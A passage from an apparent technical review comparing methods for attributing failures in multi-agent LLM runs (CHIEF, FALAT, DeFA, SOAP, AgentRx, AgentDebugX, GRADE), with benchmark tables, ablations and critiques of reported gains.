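| AgenTracer | 69.10 | 20.70 | 69.62 | 42.90 | not reported | not reported |
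| GraphTracer | 74.91 | 28.63 | 76.64 | 49.97 | not reported | not reported |
| CHIEF | 77.59 | 29.31 | 76.80 | 52.00 | 55,085 | 19,504 |

FAMAS beats CHIEF on one measure, step-level accuracy on Magentic-One, the hand-crafted system. It found the right step in 24 of 58 failures, and CHIEF found it in 17. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer runs give FAMAS more data for its statistics. But FAMAS used six to eight times as many tokens as CHIEF, and it requires a system that can still be run.

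CHIEF's lead over the strongest methods that don't need reruns is small. At step level on Magentic-One, it beats both ECHO and GraphTracer by less than one failure. On the 126 failures from generated systems, it beats GraphTracer by two to three. Its lead over ECHO there is much larger, at 23 percentage points, but part of that gap may come from the models used. CHIEF ran on DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode, while the other methods ran with their default settings or had their scores taken from earlier papers. With Qwen3-235B, CHIEF's step-level accuracy on generated systems was only 32.53%.

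When Wang and colleagues withheld the correct answer, CHIEF's step-level accuracy fell from 52.00% to 45.60% on generated systems and stayed the same on Magentic-One.

### What the ablation leaves untested

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of CHIEF mattered by removing the search based on acceptance criteria, the final screening for the error's origin, or both.

| Version | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
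|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, no graph | 50.00 | 5.17 | 61.11 | 13.49 |
| Graph only | 37.93 | 18.96 | 66.66 | 24.60 |
| Graph and search | 51.72 | 22.41 | 61.11 | 34.12 |
| Graph and screening | 50.00 | 22.41 | 65.07 | 26.98 |
| Complete CHIEF | 77.59 | 29.31 | 76.80 | 52.00 |

On Magentic-One, giving the model the graph raised the number of correctly identified steps from 3 to 11 but lowered the number of correctly identified agents from 29 to 22. Wang and colleagues think the dense graph overloads a model that has no guidance on how to use it. With all-at-once, the model may also have been naming likely agents without locating their mistakes. In *LongRCA Bench*, a larger collection of failures from five sources, always naming the role most often at fault in each source would be right 40.3% of the time.

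A method can also name the correct step from its position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested rules that don't read the log. On Who&When, always naming the last step is right in about 12% of the Magentic-One runs, and always naming the first is right in about 16% of the generated runs. All-at-once scored below both rules. About half of the graph's 14-point gain on Magentic-One therefore only brings the model up to the level of a fixed guess.

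The gain may not come from the edges either. The graph-only version also includes the division into subtasks, the retrieved solutions, the summaries of each agent's behaviour and several extra passes over the log. No version removes only the edges.

Wang and colleagues never tested the search or the screening without the graph, so their results don't show how well these stages would work without any edges. Acceptance criteria could work on a flat log divided into subtasks, and checking the subtasks from last to first requires only their order. On generated systems, adding the search to the graph raised step-level accuracy by 9.5 points, adding the screening raised it by 2.4, and adding both raised it by 27.4. The two stages evidently work well together, perhaps because screening is easier once the search has produced a short list.

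### Invented edges and borrowed solutions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invented edge can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In the print-shop run, suppose the model added a false edge showing that step 11 took its requirements from an earlier summary that had omitted self-service printing. CHIEF would then attribute the browsing agent's error to that summary. Conversely, if an agent uses a wrong figure from an earlier step and the graph doesn't connect the two steps, CHIEF finds no earlier cause and attributes the error to the agent that used the figure.

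The paper doesn't compare CHIEF's edges with a graph made by people, so their error rate is unknown. CHIEF's revision stage checks the subtasks, but not the edges, against the log. In AgentTrails, a reader can at least tell which edges a model proposed.

When the correct answer is available, CHIEF includes it in the prompts that build the graph. A model given the answer may identify the faulty step while building the graph and draw edges that fit that diagnosis. In that case the graph wouldn't be independent evidence for the diagnosis.

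The example bank is another reason for caution, because both the bank and Who&When's questions draw on GAIA and AssistantBench. CHIEF excludes the entry for the question it is analysing, so it can't look up the solution. But the remaining entries show how people solved similar questions, and a company debugging its own pipeline may have nothing comparable. The paper includes no test of CHIEF without the bank or on failures from other sources.

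### FALAT: labelling how errors travel

CHIEF writes a subtask's criteria with access to the rest of the log, so the criteria may repeat the agents' mistakes. FALAT, which Rafi and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to prevent this. Before it examines the steps, a language model describes what a sound run should look like, using only the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. This helps when an early error has misled all the agents, because the later steps may be consistent with that error.

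FALAT then summarises the log at three levels of detail and selects suspicious steps. For pairs of these steps, the model labels how the later one relates to the earlier one:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| follow-up | the later step builds on the earlier one |
| error shift | the later step introduces a new error or changes an inherited one |
| correction | the later step repairs the earlier one's error |
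| redundancy | the later step repeats earlier information |
| no influence | the later step doesn't use the earlier one |
| dead end | nothing later uses the earlier step's output |

FALAT uses the labels to discard steps whose errors couldn't have reached the final answer. From up to three remaining candidates, the model chooses the earliest step that introduced an error and whose correction would likely have made the run succeed. It judges this without rerunning the task. Finally, it compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

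A wrong label can lead FALAT to discard the true cause. In the print-shop run, the model might label the planner's objection to the unsuitable shop as a correction. FALAT could then discard step 11, even though the browsing agent went on to make a similar mistake.

Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on Who&When and reran CHIEF with the same three models. The table gives step-level accuracy in percent.

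| Model | CHIEF, generated | FALAT, generated | CHIEF, Magentic-One | FALAT, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.0 | 42.0 | 13.8 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 10.3 | 29.1 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 25.9 |

FALAT scores highest in every comparison, but CHIEF's scores are far below those in its original paper. On Magentic-One, CHIEF with DeepSeek V3.2 scored 10.3% in the rerun, compared with 29.31% originally. Withholding the correct answer can't explain the drop, since doing so didn't change this score in the original experiment. Rafi and colleagues may not have used the model's thinking mode, as Wang and colleagues did. FALAT's best results, 46.0% and 29.1%, are almost the same as the 45.60% and 29.31% that Wang and colleagues reported for CHIEF without the answer, so whether FALAT is more accurate depends on which CHIEF scores are more representative.

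A second rerun, by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, also produced low scores. Using GPT-4o and without access to the correct answer, CHIEF found the right step in 25.93% of generated runs and 14.94% of Magentic-One runs. This was still slightly better than any of the three original Who&When methods with the same model. On Correct-Error, a larger benchmark, CHIEF scored 38.56%, below the plain step-by-step method's 44.47%.

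FALAT's ablation, run with GPT-5.4 Mini, suggests that labelled dependencies help a little. Removing the labels lowered step-level accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on generated systems and from 22.2% to 18.8% on Magentic-One, so about six and two fewer failures were traced to the correct step. Removing the three-level summary lowered accuracy more, by 10.3 and 5.0 points. The paper doesn't specify whether the version without labels kept any unlabelled links between steps.

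### DeFA: the same steps with and without edges

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) builds two graphs. The first records how information moved through the whole run. To find some of its edges, a language model studies the log's format and writes rules for pairing messages, such as a tool request with its result, and an ordinary program applies them. To find the others, the model looks for steps that used earlier content and explains what each step took and how it used it. If the log is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

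The second graph covers the failure. The model picks out steps that may have broken the task's requirements, then traces where each problem came from and how later steps handled it. In a final call, the model compares these steps and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. If several would have, it chooses the one that explains the failure most directly, which isn't necessarily the earliest.

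In one example, the task is to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten lists. A browsing agent retrieves a ranking at step 12, an assistant compares the lists at step 16, and step 19 gives the count as five. The correct count is six. The table from step 12 has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and included the eleventh-place film, *Wonder Woman 1984*. DeFA and the annotators both attribute the error to step 16. The graph's edges lead from step 12 to 16 to 19, and the first edge shows the reader which table to compare with the assistant's list.

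With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When failures. The best competing method scored 43.5%, and all-at-once scored 17.9%. Deng and colleagues didn't rerun CHIEF or FALAT. In their ablation, which also used GLM-5.2, they measured how often the labelled step was among those that reached the final call.

| Version | Labelled step reached the final call | Step-level accuracy |
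|---|---|---|
| Complete DeFA | 83.2% | 52.7% |
| No division into segments | 75.0% | 44.6% |
| No dependency graph | 77.7% | 42.4% |
| No failure graph | 78.8% | 40.8% |
| Neither graph | 73.4% | 36.4% |
| Failure graph without its edges | 83.2% | 40.2% |

The last row is the best evidence in these three papers that edges help. In that version, the final call received the same steps and log text, but not the failure graph's edges or their explanations. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points, or about 23 failures. This was slightly worse than using no failure graph at all, so the extra steps the graph had found didn't help without the edges.

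The explanations may be responsible for much of this difference. Each one describes how a later step used an earlier step's information and how it affected the outcome, and a model might benefit just as much from reading them in a plain list. Deng and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the explanations and removed only the edges. A later section covers experiments with deliberately rewired edges, which address this more directly.

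Much of DeFA's advantage over all-at-once doesn't depend on either graph. The complete system scored 34.8 points higher than all-at-once, and the version without either graph still scored 36.4%, which is 18.5 points higher. The segments, the selection of suspicious steps and the final comparison probably produced most of that 18.5-point gain.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether DeFA's diagnoses lead to better agents. They used Trace2Skill, which rewrites an agent's instructions using lessons from its past runs, and replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 points across four settings. The comparison didn't include a version of DeFA without its graphs, so it doesn't show whether the edges contributed.

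### Dependencies from a model's attention

A language model doesn't have to write the edges. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues developed SOAP, which feeds the log to a small open model and measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while processing a later one. SOAP gives every step a base score $S$ for how unusual it looks compared with the steps of other failed runs. It then adds part of the later steps' scores:

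$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the average score of the steps after $i$, weighted by their attention to step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose step 11 scores 2 and step 13 scores 5, and step 13 is the last step and the only one that draws on step 11. With $\gamma = 0.8$, step 11 rises to 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 and overtakes step 13, which stays at 5. But an error-free step that step 13 also drew on would get a similar boost, so the base scores still have to distinguish that step from step 11.

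With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, SOAP found the right step in 47.62% of generated runs and 34.48% of Magentic-One runs, without receiving the correct answers. SOAP needs a collection of other failed runs for comparison, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also used some labelled runs to choose its settings. Attention is weak evidence of dependency because it comes from a model reading the log afterwards, not from the agents that did the work.

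### High scores on injected errors

DeFA scored much higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When. With GLM-5.2, it found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs. But the all-at-once method, which uses no graph, reached 69.7%, so most of these failures were easy to locate from a flat log.

One reason is that runs in the full benchmark are shorter, averaging 7.5 steps compared with 22.2 in Who&When. Another possible reason is that the errors in *Who&When Pro* are artificial, and injecting them can leave traces in the wording.

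In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested this with a simple classifier that scores each step from its own words, without comparing it to other steps. Using only the agents' written reasoning, it found the injected error in all 311 runs of one system, ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another, smolagents. The two systems account for more than half of the benchmark's 6,257 text runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found only 56% to 59% of the errors in ALFAgent, which suggests that these models weren't using the same clues. Xu and Gao couldn't tell whether the classifier was detecting traces of the injection or mistakes that were plain from the text.

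A model trained on such labels can learn to detect a side effect of the injection instead of the error. In ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stops after the injected error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this training lost at most nine points.

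On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both injected and natural errors, a classifier limited to the words of the current step found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace a natural error through a run.

### Natural failures in long runs

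Accuracy is still low on long runs with natural failures. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the root cause. In one run, an agent records nightly hotel prices as if they covered a two-night stay. Later agents correct an unrelated part of the budget, but the lodging cost stays wrong until the end.

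The benchmark's developers tested FALAT, ECHO and the three original Who&When methods on the full set with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These had all scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When. On the long runs, ECHO scored 13.2%, all-at-once 7.6% and FALAT only 2.8%. The developers' own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. They also compared the methods with five models on a fixed sample of 200 runs, with these step-level accuracies in percent:

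| Method | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 7.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| ECHO | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| FALAT | 2.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| RCTA | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 13.5 |

FALAT's very low score seems specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash, since it beat all-at-once with three of the other four models. It still trailed ECHO, which doesn't trace dependencies, with every model except Qwen3.5. This may be because FALAT summarises the log in separate windows, which Rafi and colleagues warn can miss dependencies between distant steps. The comparison didn't include CHIEF or DeFA.

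The labels are part of the difficulty. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. Experts reviewed the disagreements and the developers removed unresolved cases, but a method can still lose points for naming a step that a careful person would have chosen.

RCTA selects suspicious steps from summaries of the log instead of rebuilding a full graph. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and any recorded instruction from one agent to another, and uses them to judge whether an agent followed a faulty instruction or made a new mistake. The links between agents come from messages in the log, so the model doesn't have to invent them. Removing the instructions lowered step-level accuracy from 28.0% to 24.5% on the 200-run sample, a difference that could be due to chance. Among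 the 80 runs that contained such instructions, accuracy fell only where the instruction itself was the root cause.

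## AgentRx and AgentDebugX: locating failures without a task graph

Two toolkits from 2026 diagnose failed agent runs without a task graph. AgentRx, from Microsoft, tests each step of a failed run against rules that a language model writes for that run. AgentDebugX, an open-source toolkit published in July, looks for two possible sources of the failure and compares them.

AgentRx and AgentDebugX both use some information about how steps are connected, though neither builds a graph of subtasks. An AgentRx rule can compare an agent's statement with the earlier tool result it should be based on. This works like a single dependency edge, but AgentRx doesn't join such links into a path. AgentDebugX follows handovers from one agent to another, which are execution edges. When there is only one agent, it relies only on the order of steps.

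### How AgentRx turns a log into a list of violations

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) first converts logs from different systems into a common format. A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet. Global constraints come from the descriptions of the agent's tools and from the policy document it had to follow, if there is one. For example, a shop assistant must get the customer's explicit consent before cancelling an order. Dynamic constraints come from the task and the log itself, so they can refer to values that a tool returned earlier in the run.

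Every constraint $C$ has a guard, which determines whether it applies to a step, and an assertion, which the step must satisfy. The result at step $k$ is

$$\text{EVAL}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if the guard is false at step } k,\\ \text{satisfied or violated, with evidence} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Some assertions are short Python programs, and others are criteria that a language model applies. If the model can't tell from the log whether a criterion is met, AgentRx ignores that criterion, so missing evidence counts as a pass. Unlike VeriLA's checks, the constraints need neither a plan nor human labels for training.

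AgentRx lists the violations with their step numbers and evidence. A language model reads the list alongside the run and names the critical step, which Barke and colleagues define as the earliest failure from which the run never recovered. The model may disregard violations that look like false alarms or don't explain the outcome.

### A miscounted T-shirt

One of the paper's failed runs comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written policy. At step 3, the assistant gives a customer information about T-shirts without first doing the identity check the policy requires. At step 7, it miscounts the product data and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available.

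AgentRx wrote a constraint for this count. Its guard applies when the assistant mentions T-shirts at step 7. Its assertion is a program that extracts the number from the assistant's message and compares it with the number of variants marked as available in the latest product data. Suppose the data lists 12 variants, 10 of them available. The program finds that the assistant's 11 doesn't match and records a violation at step 7, with the message and the data as evidence, so a developer can confirm the error by counting the available variants.

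The policy could also produce a constraint that flags the missing identity check at step 3. The list would then contain two real violations, and the model that reads it would have to determine from the log that the earlier one is unrelated to the wrong count.

### Which failures turned out to be critical

The version of *AgentRx* listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a benchmark of 115 failed runs. Of these, 42 come from Flash, a Microsoft system that handles cloud-service incidents, and 44 are Magentic-One runs from Who&When. The other 29 come from τ-bench. A later version adds ten τ-bench runs and 45 runs from other collections, for a total of 170.

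Annotators marked every failure in a run before choosing the critical one. Three of them independently labelled the same 30 runs, and their agreement averaged 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement. The table shows the percentage of runs from each source whose critical failure fell into each category in the later version.

| Category | What went wrong | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
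| Instructions or plan not followed | the agent skipped or added steps | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 |
| Invented information | the agent made up, altered or left out facts | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Invalid tool call | the agent sent malformed arguments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread tool output | the agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Misunderstood goal | the agent planned for the wrong aim | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 |
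| Underspecified request | the agent lacked necessary information | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Unsupported request | no available tool could do the job | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Guardrail | a safety policy or website blocked the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 |
| System failure | the agent couldn't connect to a tool | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 |

Malformed tool calls are among the easiest errors for a rule to catch, but they were never the critical failure in these three sources, perhaps because the tool returns an error message and the agent can try again. The critical failure was much more often a misread tool result. A constraint can catch that only if it compares the agent's statement with the result, as the T-shirt constraint does.

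### Where the 23.6% gain comes from

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced the toolkit, reports that AgentRx brought a "23.6% absolute improvement" in locating failures. The paper's results don't support reading this as 23.6 percentage points, which is what "absolute" would mean. The table shows step-level accuracy in percent on the original 115 failures. The baseline is a language model that reads the run and the category definitions. The checklist adds yes-or-no questions about each category. In the middle columns, AgentRx wrote all of a run's constraints in one pass.

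| Source | Baseline | Violations added | Checklist added | Both added | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 32.2 | 47.1 | 32.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Flash | 80.9 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Magentic-One | 31.8 | 25.0 | 31.8 | 24.2 | 31.8 |

Between the baseline and the best setting, accuracy rose by 21.8 points on τ-bench, 2.4 on Flash and none on Magentic-One. No source gained 23.6 points, and the average gain was about 8. The published figure matches the average of the three relative gains:

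$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{54.0-32.2}{32.2}+\frac{83.3-80.9}{80.9}+0\right)\approx 23.6\%.$$

AgentRx located about seven more of the 115 failures than the baseline. Even this gain overstates the constraints' contribution, because Barke and colleagues reported the best setting for each source. On Flash, that setting used the checklist without any violations. On Magentic-One, adding the violations lowered accuracy by almost seven points.

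The violations helped substantially on τ-bench, the only one of the three sources with a policy document. The policy explains only part of the gain. Accuracy was 48.3% with the checklist and both kinds of constraint, compared with 41.4% with only the global constraints and 43.7% with only the dynamic ones, which don't come directly from the policy. Shorter logs may also have helped. Magentic-One's logs are over three times as long as τ-bench's, and Barke and colleagues suspect that a model writing constraints for such a long log in one pass misses relevant details. When they had the model write constraints one step at a time on the 27 Magentic-One runs with at most 50 steps, accuracy with the checklist and violations rose from 42.0% to 46.9%, a difference of about one run.

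The later version of the paper also reports tests with o3, another OpenAI model, which show a similar pattern. The violations and checklist together raised accuracy from 29.1% to 34.2% on τ-bench and from 61.9% to 69.8% on Flash, but lowered it slightly on Magentic-One.

A long list of violations can also make the useful one hard to find. Constraints written by DeepSeek V3.2 flagged 356 violations on τ-bench, where annotators had marked 52 failures. The extra violations aren't all false alarms, since several constraints can flag the same mistake, but the model reading the list still has to sort through them.

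The later version's new headline figure is an average improvement of 75% over earlier work. Barke and colleagues point out that their baseline is already strong, because its prompt includes the failure categories and the procedure the human annotators followed. Some of the 75% may therefore come from a better prompt rather than the constraints.

### How DeepDebug compares two suspects

*AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) organises debugging as a loop in which the software detects a failure, attributes it to a step, proposes a correction and reruns the task. The software first uses fixed rules to detect problems such as malformed tool calls and agents that repeat themselves without progress. If the rules can't classify a failure, a language model looks for one of 19 known types.

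DeepDebug is the part that attributes the failure. *AgentDebugX and the Closed-Loop Debugging Gap* (2026), an article about using the toolkit with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes its four stages:

1. A language model reads the whole run and names a suspected step.
2. DeepDebug searches for another suspect independently. In a run with several agents, it starts at the visible failure and follows the handovers backwards. In a single-agent run, it repeatedly halves the range of steps and rereads what remains.
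3. If the suspects differ, the model compares them side by side, with their inputs, outputs and later effects.
4. The model names the responsible agent and step, quotes its evidence and suggests one correction.

On its first reading of the Lisbon run, the model might identify the scheduler at step 17 as the cause of a plan that lasts eight and a half hours. It might then follow the handovers back to the planning agent at step 2, whose brief left out the six-hour limit. By comparing the brief with the schedule, it could find that the scheduler never received the limit. But handovers show only which agent acted next. If the planning agent had handed over to a restaurant agent before the search for sights, following the handovers back would also lead through the restaurant agent's steps, even though the plan used nothing from them.

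DeepDebug with Qwen3.5-9B identified both the right agent and the right step in 28.8% of the 184 Who&When failures (about 53), compared with 21.7% (about 40) for the strongest method that reads the run only once. DeepDebug used about 12,800 tokens per run, compared with 8,100 for a single reading of the whole run. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from following handovers and how much came from examining the log again.

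The toolkit has no task graph, but it can present its diagnosis as a chain. The *AgentDebugX* page on PyPI describes a command that prints the failure like a Python error report, with the root cause at the top and the visible failure at the bottom. The chain gives developers an explanation of how the error spread, but the model may have inferred a link that the pipeline didn't record.

### Rerunning 73 failed tasks

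Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses lead to successful repairs. A research agent running on Qwen3.5-9B had failed 73 GAIA tasks. With DeepDebug's suggested correction, it solved 13 of them (18%) in a single rerun. Three self-correction methods without DeepDebug's diagnosis each solved between four and six.

Overall accuracy rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 165 tasks, 92 of which the agent had originally solved. The self-correction methods would have raised accuracy to between 58.2% and 59.4%. To get the gain to 63.6% in practice, a developer has to know which answers are wrong. GAIA has reference answers, but a company's own pipeline usually doesn't, and rerunning every task could make some correct answers wrong.

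The competing methods also had a rerun, so a lucky second attempt probably doesn't explain all of DeepDebug's lead. But as with GraSP, a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was right.

Errors that produce no error message are the hardest for this approach. On the Hugging Face page for *AgentDebugX*, a reader asked what happens when a tool returns a wrong but well-formed result and the agent carries on. According to the reply, this was the hard case, and the developers were still working on it.

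### What a violation shows and what a path adds

A violation comes with evidence that lets a developer confirm a step broke a rule, but it doesn't show whether the mistake affected the final result. A dependency path shows how information reached the result, but a developer still has to check whether any of it was wrong. In the ROMA example, the path accurately traces the wrong player's age back to last season's table.

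Debugging the Lisbon run requires both kinds of evidence. A constraint that the plan must fit into six hours would flag the schedule at step 17. To flag step 2, the model would also have to write a constraint that the brief must contain every limit in the request. If it does, and another constraint flags a weather lookup at step 3 for using the wrong date, the list will have violations at steps 2, 3 and 17. Dependency edges would show that the brief led to the schedule and that no later step used the weather result. Without the edges, the model has to reconstruct those relations from the log each time, and so does anyone deciding which steps to rerun after the repair.

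*AgentTether* (2026) argues for dependency edges using 83 failed runs of a banking agent. Each root error was followed by an average of 3.2 further violated checks, so searching the part of the run with the most violations would often miss the root error. But the paper defines the root error as the earliest required step that the agent violated, so a chronological list of the same violations would always show it first. Edges are needed when the earliest violation did no harm, as with the missing identity check in the T-shirt run, or when a later step repaired it.

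### Why the published scores can't rank the methods

AgentRx's results range from 31.8% on Magentic-One to 83.3% on Flash. A typical Flash run has only three steps, so a random guess would often be right, while a typical Magentic-One run has 33. If a graph method and AgentRx were tested on different benchmarks, their scores could differ this much for reasons unrelated to graphs.

The two benchmarks can also label the same run differently. In one Who&When run, the annotators blamed step 3, where a browsing agent couldn't open a document. Barke and colleagues moved the label to step 33 because the coordinating agent had recovered from the earlier problem by switching to a file-reading agent, which then tried to open a file that didn't exist. A method that selects step 3 would therefore be scored as correct on Who&When but 30 steps off on the other benchmark.

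Deng and colleagues avoided these problems by running AgentRx, DeepDebug and their own graph-based DeFA on the same failures with the same models. The table gives their results for GLM-5.2, in percent.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 17.9 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| AgentRx | 38.6 | 67.9 | 68.0 |
| DeepDebug | 38.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
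| DeFA | 52.7 | 71.7 | 80.3 |

AgentRx scored 29 points higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When with the same model. On Who&When, AgentRx and DeepDebug each found the exact step about twice as often as the all-at-once method, so structured evidence helps there even without a graph. Neither beat all-at-once on Who&When Pro.

DeFA found the exact step most often on both benchmarks. This comparison is fairer than comparing results from separate papers, but DeFA's developers ran it, and Who&When has no policy documents for AgentRx to derive constraints from. Without its two graphs, DeFA did about as well on Who&When as AgentRx and DeepDebug, which suggests that its lead comes from the graphs.

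*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller gain, with Claude Opus 5 reading the same Who&When failures from generated systems in different forms. Step-level accuracy was 46.4% with the raw log, 48.8% when the log grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, and 52.0% with a graph. On a set of this size, grouping the steps added about three correct answers, and the graph added about four more.

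DeFA's lead also depends on how exact the answer has to be. When Deng and colleagues accepted any step within three of the labelled one, DeFA's advantage over DeepDebug on Who&When shrank from 14.1 points to 2.7. On this looser measure, all-at-once did best with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepDebug did best with Qwen3.8-Max. A developer who reads a few steps on either side of the suggested step would therefore find the labelled error about as often with any of the three methods.

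## GRADE: testing whether the edges carry information

Deng and colleagues removed DeFA's edges together with their written explanations, so their results don't show whether the edges mattered by themselves. GRADE tests edges that have no explanations. Zhao keeps the steps of a run and the number of edges, redirects the edges to other steps, and checks whether a simple statistical model gets worse at predicting which runs failed. If the model does just as well with the redirected edges, its predictions didn't depend on which step used which.

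This tests whether a run's failure can be predicted, not whether the faulty step can be found. It requires only each run's outcome, which benchmarks usually record, whereas labels for faulty steps are scarce.

### How GRADE obtains its edges

GRADE represents each run as one graph of agents, decisions, tool calls and resources such as files or database rows. It takes the execution edges directly from the trace and marks each dependency edge as observed, declared by extra logging, or inferred.

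Zhao used six collections of runs that came without dependency edges and recovered observed edges by three rules. In coding and web runs, each access to a file or other resource gets an edge from the most recent earlier access to it. In τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a step gets an edge from the most recent step that produced an identifier it uses, such as an order number. The traces in τ-bench don't show which records a change relied on, so each important change gets an edge from every earlier database read. If an agent reads five records and then cancels an order, the cancellation gets five edges, even if only one record mattered.

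An observed edge shows only access, so proving reliance requires an experiment. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) draws edges between types of error that tend to follow one another, then tests some of those edges. It corrects the earlier error, lets the run continue with all tool outputs held fixed, and keeps the edge if the later error disappears often enough. GRADE does not test its edges this way.

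### Four measures of a five-step run

Zhao summarises the dependency edges of a run in four numbers. Let $n$ be the number of steps, $m$ the number of dependency edges, and $L$ the number of edges in the longest chain. Let $\text{out}_i$ be the number of later steps that use step $i$, and $\text{in}_i$ the number of earlier steps that step $i$ uses. Then

$$\text{density} = \frac{m}{n},\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{L}{n},\qquad \text{blast} = \frac{\max_i \text{out}_i}{n},\qquad \text{audit} = \frac{\max_i \text{in}_i}{n}.$$

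Blast is high when many steps rely on the same one, and audit is high when one step relies on many others. A longer version of Zhao's booking example illustrates both measures. The last column gives counterfeit dependencies, in which each step relies on the same number of earlier steps as in the original, but on different ones.

| Step | Action | Steps it uses | Steps it uses in the counterfeit |
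|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the room price | none | none |
| 2 | Read the traveller's budget | none | none |
| 3 | Hold the room at that price | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Compare the price with the budget | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Confirm the booking | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |

The real graph has five edges. Its longest chain, from step 1 to 3 to 5, has two edges, and three later steps use step 1. The next table compares the real graph with the counterfeit and with two graphs that anyone could draw without reading the log. One links each step only to the step before it, and the other links each step to every earlier step.

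| Graph | Density | Depth | Blast | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Counterfeit | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full history | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Every five-step run has the same values in the last two rows, so those graphs contain no information except the run's length. Density and audit are the same in the real and counterfeit graphs because each step uses the same number of steps in both.

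The measures also can't detect the out-of-date price in Zhao's example, because a price change leaves the edges and all four numbers unchanged. A person reading the graph could follow the edge from step 1 to step 5 and check whether the price was still valid. The statistical model uses only the shape of the graph, so it can learn only that some shapes are more common among failed runs.

### Run length as a rival explanation

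Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs by three coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and benchmark. In the data behind *ReCast*, failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful runs 17.2. Longer runs also tend to have more dependencies, so a graph could appear to predict failure when it only reflects run length.

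The length of a run can be a misleading sign of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs are usually longer, but when they compared runs on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter. Difficult tasks lead to both long runs and failures, so length can look like a warning sign even if a longer attempt at a given task is more likely to succeed.

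A graph summary may even be less informative than length. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this on graphs of language models' written reasoning rather than agent runs. A model given the graphs' size, density and number of connections predicted success less well than one given only length.

Zhao therefore begins with a baseline that predicts failure from four counts: steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The baseline is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Zhao then adds the four dependency measures and sees how much the prediction improves.

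The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model predicts a higher risk of failure for a randomly chosen failed run than for a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the score rises from 0.62 to 0.67, the model correctly ranks about five more of every 100 pairs of failed and successful runs.

### Gains on three of six collections

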